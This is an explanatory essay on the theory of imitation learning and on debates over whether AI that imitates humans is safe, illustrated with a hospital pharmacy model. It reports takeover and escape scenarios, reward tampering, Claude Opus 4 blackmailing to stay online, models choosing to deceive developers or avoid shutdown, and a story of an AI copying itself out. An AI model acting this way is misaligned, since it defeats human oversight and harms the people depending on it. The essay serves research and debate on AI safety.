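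A language model doesn't have a pharmacist's architecture, so it may only be able to imitate one approximately. Rohatgi and colleagues studied this case for models that generate text token by token. They measured error by squared Hellinger distance, which is small when two probability distributions over whole texts are nearly the same. Even if one of the models available to training has a small error, next-token training can choose another whose error is larger by a factor of order T, the number of tokens in the text. Any training objective that adds up a separate penalty for each token has the same problem. Another method avoids it in theory but requires an impractical amount of computing.

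*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen with unlimited data and no drift. Each text in the example is 100 tokens long, and each token is a 0 or a 1. In 99% of contexts, 0 and 1 are equally likely at every token, and in the other 1% every token is a 1. The model has a single adjustable number that governs both cases. At its lowest setting, the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances everywhere, which is exactly right in 99% of contexts. But the rare text then incurs a heavy penalty on each of its 100 tokens, and together these outweigh the slight penalties that a higher setting would add on the common texts. Training therefore pushes the number to its highest setting. The model now writes 52.5% ones in the common contexts, a small bias per token that adds up over a whole text, and its chance of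 writing the rare text correctly is still only about 1 in 40 trillion.

Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method that reduces the factor from order T to order √T for a simple class of models with two tokens. For a text of 10,000 tokens, this is a reduction from about 10,000 to about 100. They also proved that no efficient method that must pick a model from that class can do better in general, assuming a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Large language models are far more flexible than this class, so the exact factor may not apply to them.

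Part of the disagreement about length is over which measure to use. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that the effect of length depends on the measure, and that log-loss training does not minimise Hellinger distance. In the coin example, even the best setting of the model scores poorly on KL divergence, the measure that corresponds to log loss, because every setting makes the rare text very improbable. A hospital that mostly cares how often the output goes wrong would still prefer the fair coin.

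The log-loss theorem covers an imitator's own drift because it limits the loss on the imitator's own runs. But it applies only if new tasks come from the same source as the recorded ones, so it would not apply to a summer when the mix of shortages changes.

### Continuous actions

The log-loss argument gives no useful limit for continuous actions such as steering angles. An imitator can exactly match a pharmacist's decision to approve an order, but it will almost never exactly match a driver's steering angle, so the chance of some departure during a run is 1.

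Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study physical systems in which the effect of any push dies away exponentially fast. The demonstrator always responds in the same way to the same state, and small changes in the state cause only small changes in the response. The paper proves that even under these conditions, there are systems for which every imitator that is smooth and predictable in the same way makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrator's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 10% at each step, for example, is almost 14,000 times its original size after a hundred steps.

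The proof uses two possible worlds. Each has its own physics and its own demonstrator, who keeps that world stable, and the recordings do not show which world the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but a poor imitation of the demonstrator. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrator well on the recorded states destabilises one of the two worlds, where even a tiny error compounds. In simulations of a system built this way, random inputs, or none, led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every trained imitator.

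The result depends on the form of the imitator, not on how a developer trains it, so a better method of training on the same recordings would not help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that an imitator can avoid the exponential growth in error in their construction if it commits to several actions at a time, or if it uses a diffusion model, which generates actions with more complex randomness. Both techniques were already popular in robotics, where engineers usually justified them by the variety of human demonstrations. Plain imitation also keeps the error under control if the demonstrator's runs spread widely enough over the possible states. If the system itself is unstable and the recordings are not spread out, no method that learns from recordings alone avoids the exponential growth.

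None of this applies directly to a model that answers questions on a hospital ward, because its outputs are discrete tokens, though it would apply to one that controls an infusion pump. Many robot models fall in between, because they round each movement to one of a fixed list of values and then predict that value like a token. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), theoretical guarantees for this common practice remain limited.

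### The coverage bound

All of these results leave the source of the tasks unchanged. To say something about a different source, one can compare how often each situation arose in the record with how often it will arise in use. Let C be the largest ratio, over all situations, of the new probability to the old. Then

expected loss in the new domain ≤ C × expected loss in the old domain

The new expected loss is the sum, over situations, of each situation's new probability times its loss. If no loss is negative, replacing each new probability with C times the old one can't make the sum smaller, so the new expected loss is at most C times the old one.

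Suppose questions about shortages make up 1% of the transcripts but 20% of what wards ask in the summer of 2026, and no other kind of question has become more than 20 times as common. C is then 20, and a model with an error rate of 0.5% on the transcripts will err at most 10% of the time that summer. A model would reach this limit if it got half the shortage questions wrong and everything else right. The same arithmetic works for any kind of loss, so it can bound the rate of lies to wholesalers as well as the rate of wrong doses, provided someone has measured how often the model lies in the old domain.

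For tasks with many steps, the new domain includes the situations that the imitator's own actions bring about. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) combines the two effects and shows that the extra loss is at most the smaller of T × C × u × e and T² × e. With T = 100, e = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 20, the limit is 20 instead of 100. This theorem explains why plain imitation often works better than the quadratic bound suggests. If demonstrators wander enough to visit, even rarely, every situation that the imitator will reach, C is finite and the recordings contain some examples of recovery. The paper's method can then remove the factor C without further questions to the demonstrator. It uses a simulator to find which situations the imitator reaches, and corrects the training for the difference between those and the recorded ones.

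If a situation has zero probability in the record but nonzero probability in the new domain, C is infinite and the bound sets no limit. The model may still do well there, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Read literally, this happens all the time with language models, since nearly every prompt is new word for word. The bound becomes useful only when one sorts messages into kinds, such as "a question about a shortage of a cancer drug", and compares how common each kind is. But the old error rate for a kind applies to a new message of that kind only if the model treats the new message like the old ones. This matters most when a message combines familiar elements in a new way. The theorem assumes that the model handles such a message as it handled the familiar cases, and experiments are needed to check whether it does.

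*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" differently, to mean the probability that a pre-trained model gives to good answers. It proves that next-token prediction tends to produce models with good coverage, which helps later training find and strengthen those answers. A model could give a reasonable probability to good answers on every recorded topic and still be used in a domain where C is infinite.

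### Causal confusion

An imitator can predict its demonstrator almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver whose brake light is on is nearly always still braking a moment later, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. When that model drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the model fails to brake. The second model has less information, but it has to learn to brake for what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

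Something similar could happen in the pharmacy. If the software adds a "restricted" label to a drug once a pharmacist starts rationing it, the label will predict rationing extremely well in the transcripts. A model that relies on the label would not ration ifosfamide until someone else had started rationing it.

de Haan and colleagues cite measurements by Wang and colleagues of the same effect in a realistic driving game. One model saw the car's recent path and the other did not.

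| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Developers usually choose between models by their scores on held-out recordings. Here, the model that scored better at predicting the human driver had nearly twice as many collisions.

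Spencer and colleagues dispute de Haan's diagnosis in these driving examples. The model can see everything that matters, so ordinary training would find the right rule if the model were flexible enough and had unlimited data that included every combination of light and pedestrian. They attribute the failure to a shift between the situations in the record and the situations the imitator creates. A pedestrian ahead with the brake light off is rare in the recordings, since it lasts only until the driver reacts, but it is common for an imitator that fails to react. C is large in this case, and I think they are right about the examples. They agree that de Haan's diagnosis holds when the demonstrator knew something that the recordings leave out, as the pharmacist with the kidney results did.

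Sometimes more data would not help an imitator. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot model that can fit part of the demonstrator's action exactly by copying its own input. Because this shortcut is the exact solution to the imitation problem, no amount of data removes it. The paper also lists recent problems similar to the brake light example, including robot models that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore the spoken instruction. Engineers have found a separate fix for each problem, but no one has shown that any of them works in another case.

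de Haan and colleagues propose to find the true causes by experiment. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, so that it contains a policy for each guess about what drives the demonstrator. Then they either let these policies act and compare the scores, or ask the demonstrator about the situations in which the policies disagree most. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, because each answer only has to separate a small number of guesses. Both require something beyond the recordings, and the first, which selects policies by their results, is no longer pure imitation.

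### Stopping and asking for help

When the record doesn't determine what a demonstrator would do, an imitator could at least avoid guessing. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an imitator that may stop partway through a task. They point out that if the new environment contains only situations absent from the old one, even infinitely many recordings from the old environment can't determine what the demonstrator would do in the new one.

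Their method keeps a small set of policies that all fit the recordings. One of them acts, and it stops as soon as another would do something different. They prove that, with enough data, such an imitator rarely stops in the old environment and does almost as well as the demonstrator in the new one until it stops. The proof allows any change in how the environment responds to actions, but the developer must have recordings of the demonstrator at work in the new environment, although these need not show the actions. The method would suit a self-driving car if there is plenty of dashcam film from the next city, but not a shortage that nobody has yet dealt with, because there would be no recordings of it.

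Goel and colleagues tested a practical version in which a demonstrator took over whenever the imitator stopped, and measured how much of the gap between plain imitation and the demonstrator this closed. For a pendulum that had become 40% heavier, it closed 99.8% of the gap, while stopping in only 2.4% of runs with the original pendulum. For a walking robot that had lost 60% of its motor torque, it closed 51%. When the robot was instead given a single shove at the start, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations resembled familiar ones and the committee members agreed. In one setting of an Atari game, where the expert had taken the same action in every recorded situation, the committee members were near copies of each other and the method never stopped.

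Most of the theory assumes a long series of separate attempts, as if a driver received a new car after each crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its setting is one unbroken history, in which the imitator starts with no knowledge of the demonstrator and can let the demonstrator choose the next action at any time.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of models that predicted the action well. It then ranks the models by weight and uses only the top ones. A model is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses. The imitator takes each action with the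 lowest probability that any of these top models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

Suppose two models remain for the question of what to do about ifosfamide.

| | Ration | Order more | Ask the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | |
| Model 2 | 40% | 60% | |
| Imitator | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The imitator never asks for help when the top models agree. It will not take an action on its own if any of those models gives that action zero probability.

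Cohen and colleagues assume that the true demonstrator is on the list, with a starting weight w. Their first guarantee is that the true model always stays among the top models with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is at least 90% if the developer sets α to a tenth of w. As long as the true model stays there, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's. The result closest to a safety guarantee limits how probable an event can become when the imitator acts, if that event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. This limit tends to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. The theorem also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it, which would fail if a wholesaler treated a machine's orders differently from a pharmacist's.

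The limit tends to zero extremely slowly. With w = 0.01, α = 0.001 and two possible actions, the formula gives a probability below 1, even over a single step, only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰. The theorem shows that this kind of caution works in principle, but a hospital could not use its numbers because no estimate of a pharmacist's conduct could be that precise.

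Asking has a proven limit too. Take the probability of asking at each step, cube it, and add up the results over all time. The expected total is at most

A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions. Because the total is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, although it may never stop entirely. With the same figures, the limit is about 4.8 trillion, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for trillions of steps.

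In practice, the imitator may query the demonstrator far less often than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent's tastes. Over 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 called for a recommendation, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the twenty runs. If every model starts with the same weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries. This gap suggests that the limit is loose, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that better bounds may exist. They also suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which in many cases would quickly raise the weight of the true model.

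Of these remedies, only asking could help in a situation the record lacks entirely, and only if the top models disagree there and a demonstrator is available to answer. The guarantee depends heavily on the realizability assumption. If the true demonstrator is among the top models, any mistake the others share will produce a disagreement with it. If the list leaves out the real pharmacist, it might contain only models that are confident and wrong in the same way, and the imitator would then act without asking. Even a correct list leaves a difficulty for the model that controls every hospital's stock, because the theorem ties the model to whatever a pharmacist would answer, and no pharmacist has ever had to answer that question.

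## The view that a good imitator of humans is safe

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who with Neel Nanda proved the theorem about an imitator that asks for help, also defend a broader claim that needs no mathematics. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system that learns to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument runs as follows:

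1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of making everyone else defenceless.
2. If someone did, they would very probably not accept human extinction.
3. A system that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. Advanced imitators will probably imitate humans well.

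An advanced imitator will therefore probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter add that because the argument is so simple, a contrary conclusion would be surprising, and anyone who holds one should justify every step with care. They then answer six contrary arguments, most of which imagine that part of the system develops its own goals and takes over the system's behaviour.

The basic idea appeared earlier in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which held that an agent that imitates aligned humans well enough should be aligned too, and added that a useful imitator must imitate them just as well in novel situations. Cohen and Hutter assume much less about the demonstrators. Their argument works even if most people are selfish or dishonest, as long as hardly anyone would let humanity die out.

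### The training target

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Training moves both kinds of system towards a target, and more computing power usually gets them closer to it. A perfect imitator behaves like a person, whereas a perfect reward maximiser may do something terrible, because the reward is only a stand-in for what its designers wanted.

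*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but the adult bear may realise that it can take the fish. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so an agent that understood this could get the most reward by seizing control of that memory and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. In the pharmacy, the model rewarded for every day without a shortage might learn to alter the stock records, whereas a perfect imitator would alter them only as often as pharmacists do.

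Cohen and Hutter think a reinforcement learning agent could understand our wishes perfectly and still choose whatever earns the most reward. For such agents, they therefore reject an argument people sometimes use to dismiss the danger of AI, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what we want. The argument comes much closer to working for an imitator, because an imitator chooses its actions by predicting what people do.

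The claim does not cover reinforcement learning agents or any other artificial agents that plan over the long term, which excludes the best-known AI systems. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. The safety argument therefore applies to a base model, and probably to one fine-tuned only on human examples, but not to a chatbot also trained with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to distinguish between the two kinds of system, so that burdensome rules for imitators do not delay restrictions on long-term planners.

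### Power that nobody has held

Vasco Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of the paper on an online forum, where a commenter accepted its conclusion but disputed its first premise. The commenter argued that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, which is no evidence of what people would do if they could. There are "zero data" on people who suddenly hold such power, the commenter said, and it is easy to imagine that some of them would subjugate everyone else. The commenter thought imitators were probably safe because they would not become that powerful. But weakness would make almost any kind of AI safe, so this is a poor reason to prefer imitators.

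Grilo replied that few people want so much power. Someone who receives 10 million dollars can look after their family by investing it, and has little reason to take large risks to pursue 10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that seized it suddenly would be a bad imitator. Many imitators would exist at once, and each would limit what the others could do. Hardly anyone would choose extinction, because it would kill their own friends and family and leave nobody to admire them.

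The commenter agreed that diminishing returns would make a good imitator wary of large risks, but disagreed that people don't want power. The commenter thought people gain power slowly because they have no faster way to do it, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without general consent, given a way to take and keep it.

This exchange leaves the second premise better supported than the first. The human record is full of people who protect their children and care what others think of them, and these motives would give someone with total power a reason not to let humanity die out. The record offers much less evidence that people would refrain from taking such power. It includes rulers who had nearly unlimited power over a single country, and some of them used it for mass murder.

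Even the second premise has two gaps. First, if very few people would accept extinction, some still would, and an imitator that samples faithfully will sometimes act like them. Suppose that one person in ten thousand would accept extinction, and that copies of an imitator had the power to end humanity on ten thousand separate occasions. The chance that at least one copy would do so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Second, people can cause disasters they would never accept. A well-meaning person with unprecedented power might make a mistake no one has made before, and a faithful imitator might make it too.

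### What "imitates well" has to mean

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, whose meaning changes with the situation. On the human record, an imitator imitates well if it accurately predicts recordings kept out of its training. Developers can measure this, but no recording shows a person with total control over humanity, so the coverage bound provides no guarantee about that situation.

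One could instead require the imitator to do what its demonstrator would have done in the new situation. If the demonstrator is one particular pharmacist, there may well be a fact about what she would do with total power, even though nobody can check it. But a language model has millions of demonstrators, and its context affects which of them it imitates, so "what a human would do" has no single answer. This matters a great deal if one person in ten would seize the money, but hardly at all for a choice that nearly everyone would make the same way, as Cohen and Hutter think is true of extinction.

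The first premise regains much of its plausibility under a third meaning, which compares whole histories instead of single choices, as the theorem by Cohen and colleagues does. A pharmacist who starts work in an ordinary hospital will almost certainly never control humanity, whether because she lacks the ability or the desire. An imitator that matches her at every step will not either, so nobody needs to know what she would do with that power. The theorem's limits are loose, but this reasoning seems sound, and it answers the forum objection for an imitator that starts with ordinary powers.

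That answer no longer holds if the imitator has abilities its demonstrator lacked, because the same action may then have different effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that developers can run millions of copies of an AI, that these copies can exchange information far faster than people talk, and that each can draw on broader knowledge than any one person has. It concludes that imitation alone might take an AI beyond human capabilities. For example, a million copies could each do only what a pharmacist would do, yet together end up in a position no pharmacist has ever been in.

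This could happen without anyone seizing power. The model that controls every hospital's stock does so because a developer installed it everywhere, and every order it sent might be one that a careful pharmacist would have sent. An imitator's safety therefore depends on how people deploy it as well as on how closely it resembles them.

### Harm short of extinction

People lie, cheat and overthrow governments, so a system that did these things could still be an excellent imitation. A model that staged a coup in one country would be consistent with both of the first two premises. If it then ruled the whole world as a tyrant, it would contradict only the first, the premise the forum commenter attacked. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction and doesn't rule out lesser harms.

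*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that models will absorb these habits from human text, along with the human drives for self-preservation and power. The context can bring out a very specific persona, which may be unkind. Instructions offer only limited protection. If a prompt tells the model to make only true statements, a good predictor will still sometimes produce a falsehood, because people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes.

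*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes keeping a superhuman planner from some forbidden act by tying it to a cautious imitator. The method depends on a related condition, that the demonstrators never attempt the act. Demonstrators might meet this condition for ending humanity, but they are unlikely to meet it for lying. The ward's model could exaggerate its number of patients to get more ifosfamide from a wholesaler, as a desperate pharmacist might, and this would not weaken the argument that the model is existentially safe.

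### Continuing a story about a rogue AI

One of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer comes from Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). In the story, a system called HQU learns from rewards on a huge range of tasks and from a huge amount of text. It reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI, and notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. At first it assigns only a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. But when it imagines Clippy taking over the world and setting its own reward, the predicted reward is so large that HQU's choices start to shift towards Clippy's. HQU counts this shift as more evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises to 0.1%. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. HQU soon breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out.

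HQU acts like Clippy to get reward, so it is not a pure imitator. Cohen and Hutter therefore restate the worry for a system that only predicts. Such a system might treat its recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue it the way such stories usually go. They note that Branwen considers his scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter have two replies. First, a predictor should normally favor the explanation that humans on Earth produced the text, because that explanation is true. It would treat its output as part of a story about a superintelligence only if someone deliberately started one, as the makers of ChaosGPT did. Second, even then, the model would be imitating a human author who does not know how to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in a document that connects the main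 character's actions to the internet. Even if the character conquered the world in the story, its actions would not do so in reality, because nobody can write down a plan that works.

Writing about AI influences a model's behavior more easily than the first reply implies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, changing only what the training data contained about AI. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written synthetic documents about AIs in scenarios similar to those in the first group of questions, but none for the second group. These documents made up about 1% of the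 training data for the last two versions.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the figures of 45% and 51% could reflect no preference as much as a preference for the bad option. The effect of the good examples is much clearer, and it carried over to questions without matching documents. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. But these were base models, the kind of system that Cohen and Hutter's argument covers, and training documents about AIs changed the options they chose when answering as AIs, even without a prompt that began a story about a superintelligence.

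A less controlled case comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario to stay online. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company now mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company added that its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. This is Anthropic's own diagnosis, and Opus 4 was not a pure imitator. If the diagnosis is right, though, the second reply gives no protection against harms on this scale, because many people can write an effective blackmail letter.

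The second reply is stronger in the case of a world takeover, and a model's greater knowledge does not by itself refute it. A model may have read far more chemistry than any novelist, but if it predicts novels well, it will also predict what novelists get wrong. As long as it continues the text as a human storyteller would, most of its knowledge will not appear in the story.

Tools make it harder for the model to stay in the storyteller's role. If a program carries out each command the model writes and adds the real result to the context, after a few rounds the context looks less like a novel and more like a record of someone working at a computer. The best guide to the next line is then what programmers and hackers have typed in similar sessions. HQU's break-in used a standard attack that many people know. By combining the skills of many specialists in this way, a model could write a sequence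 that none of them could have written in full. It would still have no human example for steps that nobody knows how to take, and taking over the world probably includes some of those.

The model may also stop predicting a human author. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI and then complete the sentence "This article was written by". It answered "an AI writer", although at the start of the article it had guessed a human name, Sophia. They caution that the model's further training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. They also argue that the better a piece of work is, the more likely it is to have a machine author. A brilliant game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. A model asked for a plan better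 than any person could write may therefore give its best guess at what an advanced AI would write. If that imagined AI is hostile, Hubinger and colleagues consider even a human-level guess dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's first reply assumed that humans were the true source of the text, which becomes less true as AI writes more of the text on the internet.

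## The view that a good predictor of humans need not be like one

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) is about the difference between writing a text and predicting what its writer wrote next, as a model must in pre-training. He asks readers to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and then to decide whether this task requires an intelligence greater than that of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

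Yudkowsky thinks a good predictor of humans need not be like one. His simplest example is a list in which every line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author of the list picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model that reads from left to right processes 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. As the primes get longer, multiplying them stays easy but factoring the product becomes extremely hard, so a reliable predictor of the list needs far more ability than the list's author.

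Suppose the author picks both primes at random from the 21 that have two digits, and treat each number as one token. A model that can't infer anything about the primes from their product gives each one a probability of 1/21, so its penalty on the first prime is about 3.0. A model that can factor the product narrows the first prime to two candidates, which lowers the penalty to about 0.7. Yudkowsky pointed out that a model's penalty would keep falling as it got better at factoring, even if it was already far better than the author. He did not expect the models of the time to factor large numbers.

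Much of the human record is, like this list, harder to predict than to produce, though to a lesser degree. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the text that comes before them. A hospital committee may spend a week on the wording of a shortage plan, but a model has to predict each token of it in one pass through its layers. Mistakes are also harder to predict than to make. A pharmacist at the end of a night shift can misplace a decimal point without any effort, but predicting the slip requires knowledge of the right dose and of how this pharmacist goes wrong when tired. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who guesses which errors a person would make and performs them. She can guess them all correctly without being as error-prone as the person she plays.

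He concludes that the pre-training task is different from being human, and harder, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way humans do. He adds that people who predict how a flint axe will chip don't do it with a mind that mostly behaves like flint.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied the same reasoning to character in 2025, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an actress learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. They argue that this would not make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because a drunk actress would start confusing one customer with another. They accept that people often predict anger by letting themselves feel some of it, which works because human brains share a basic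 design and one can serve as a template for another. A language model starts out with nothing in common with its demonstrators, so they expect it to find some other method.

On this view, a model's human-like output is a mask over something that "isn't very human-like at all". Yudkowsky and Soares think a model trained only on kind writing by people would still be giving a performance, even if it acted kindly and moved its users to tears. The pharmacy model's refusal to lie to a wholesaler would also be part of a performance.

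The drunkenness example gives good reason to think only that a predictor will not be in one character's state all the time. But a model might have an internal state that works as anger does in Alice, making insults more likely and patience less likely, and that is active only while the model is writing Alice's messages. That state would not make its predictions of Carol worse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that efficient reasoning about a complicated event seldom involves a detailed simulation of it, and that a simulation rarely takes over the predictor running it. Both claims are about how particular systems work, and the difficulty of predicting people does not settle whether they are true.

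### What follows from a harder task

In a long reply to the 2023 essay, one commenter accepted that predicting internet text has no human ceiling, but disputed almost everything Yudkowsky concluded from it. The commenter argued that human brains also learn by predicting, in their case what the senses will report. Without limits on time and computing power, that task would require understanding everything in the observable universe that anyone could understand. A physicist who analyses particle collisions is doing a small part of it. People therefore also face a task with no ceiling, yet they think like people. How a system thinks depends much more on the data it predicts, its architecture, and the limits on its resources than on whether its task has a ceiling.

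These limits affect which predictions are worth improving. If lists of primes supply one token in a billion, then learning to factor products of two-digit primes lowers the average penalty by about two billionths, and a model with limited capacity can use it better elsewhere. Human errors also differ in how much a model gains by predicting them. Some are systematic, and the most efficient way to predict them may be to run something like the process that causes them, which would make the model more human in that respect. Others are close to random, and a model gains little by trying to predict them. So limited resources might lead a model towards human ways of thinking or towards shortcuts that no human uses.

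Another reader offered the analogy of a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the time with no skill. We can therefore infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly.

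In the discussion, Yudkowsky confirmed a more modest reading of his essay, that predicting text is harder than being human only in the sense that most tasks are, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, because they all leave room for improvement beyond human ability. This is correct, and some people need to hear it, since one reader had met skilled engineers who believed that language models must stop at human level because humans wrote the internet. But a later reviewer objected that the essay's title and closing line describe what the models are, while its argument describes only the task they train on. That objection is sound, and it also applies to the mask.

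The second reader also proposed a way to learn more about whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or by predicting a person's reasoning one step at a time. One could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict what a person would say while reasoning through the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from following human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people. The reader expected each method to do better in some respects, since a model learns a lot about news stories that no person could put into words. As prediction approached perfection, the human steps would add almost nothing, but the reader thought AI would transform the world well before that point.

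Some evidence about how models make their predictions fits this view. Claude tracks its position in a line of text using helical curves, an unfamiliar method for a familiar result, as Yudkowsky would expect. GPT-4 could recognise most of its own false claims when it saw them separately, which also fits the picture of the actress. But keeping track of a line and checking a fact are skills, and neither finding shows whether a model that writes a kind reply has anything in it that works as kindness does in people.

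### Byrnes's objection to the actress

Byrnes answers Yudkowsky's essay in a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks Yudkowsky imagines prediction working as it does in people, with a gap between expecting something and deciding how to act on it. The actress can have purposes that her part does not reveal because she has this gap, which a base model lacks. Byrnes thinks this confusion underlies much of what Yudkowsky writes about language models, including the actress and the mask.

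If Byrnes is right, a kind reply from a base model supports much the same conclusion as a kind reply from a person. People who act kindly are seldom taking the first step in a ruthless plan, and a model that imitates them will seldom be doing so either. Byrnes does not claim that language models behave just like humans. Post-training changes them, and they may generalise in ways that people don't. For example, an odd string of text can get a model to ignore its usual limits.

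Byrnes is talking mainly about a model's output and Yudkowsky about how the model produces it, so both can be right to some extent. A model could predict a pharmacist's next message by a thoroughly inhuman method and still send the message a pharmacist would have sent. The method starts to matter in situations the human record does not cover, where two methods that agree on every transcript may give different answers. It would matter even more if the model contained something with its own goals and a way to act on them. Several writers have tried to explain how this could arise in a system trained only to imitate, and Cohen and Hutter have answered each of them.

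### A planning process learned slightly wrong

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible model biased towards simple explanations should come to approximate the process behind their decisions, and so will contain a planning process of its own. The model is unlikely to get that process exactly right. A person may plan only a limited distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn the same kind of planning without the limit. It would then have different aims from its demonstrators, and might seek power to achieve them.

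In the transcripts, for example, a pharmacist orders ifosfamide for the coming month. If the storeroom never had space for more than a month's supply, a planner that looked ahead without limit would have placed the same orders, so the transcripts would not show how far ahead the model had learned to plan. The difference might appear only when someone put the model in charge of every hospital's stock.

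Cohen and Hutter recast this as an argument about simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a model that sees people do something well may conclude that they are doing it optimally, and the optimal way to do most things includes taking control of humanity first. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. Nobody has ever seized the world to make sure of finishing a task, so even an author who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from an optimal planner. A model also has to fit all of its training data at once, and treating people as human in most contexts but as perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly complicated. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, training will probably make that change.

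This defeats the argument as Cohen and Hutter phrase it, but only makes what Krueger described less likely. His argument depends on the model leaving out a human limit in a way that makes no difference to any recorded decision. Training would not correct that error, because it would not raise the penalty. But it is hard to see how the error could go uncorrected across a large and varied record, where people are constantly running out of time, forgetting things, and settling for what is good enough. It could more easily go uncorrected if the record were a few years of transcripts from a single pharmacy.

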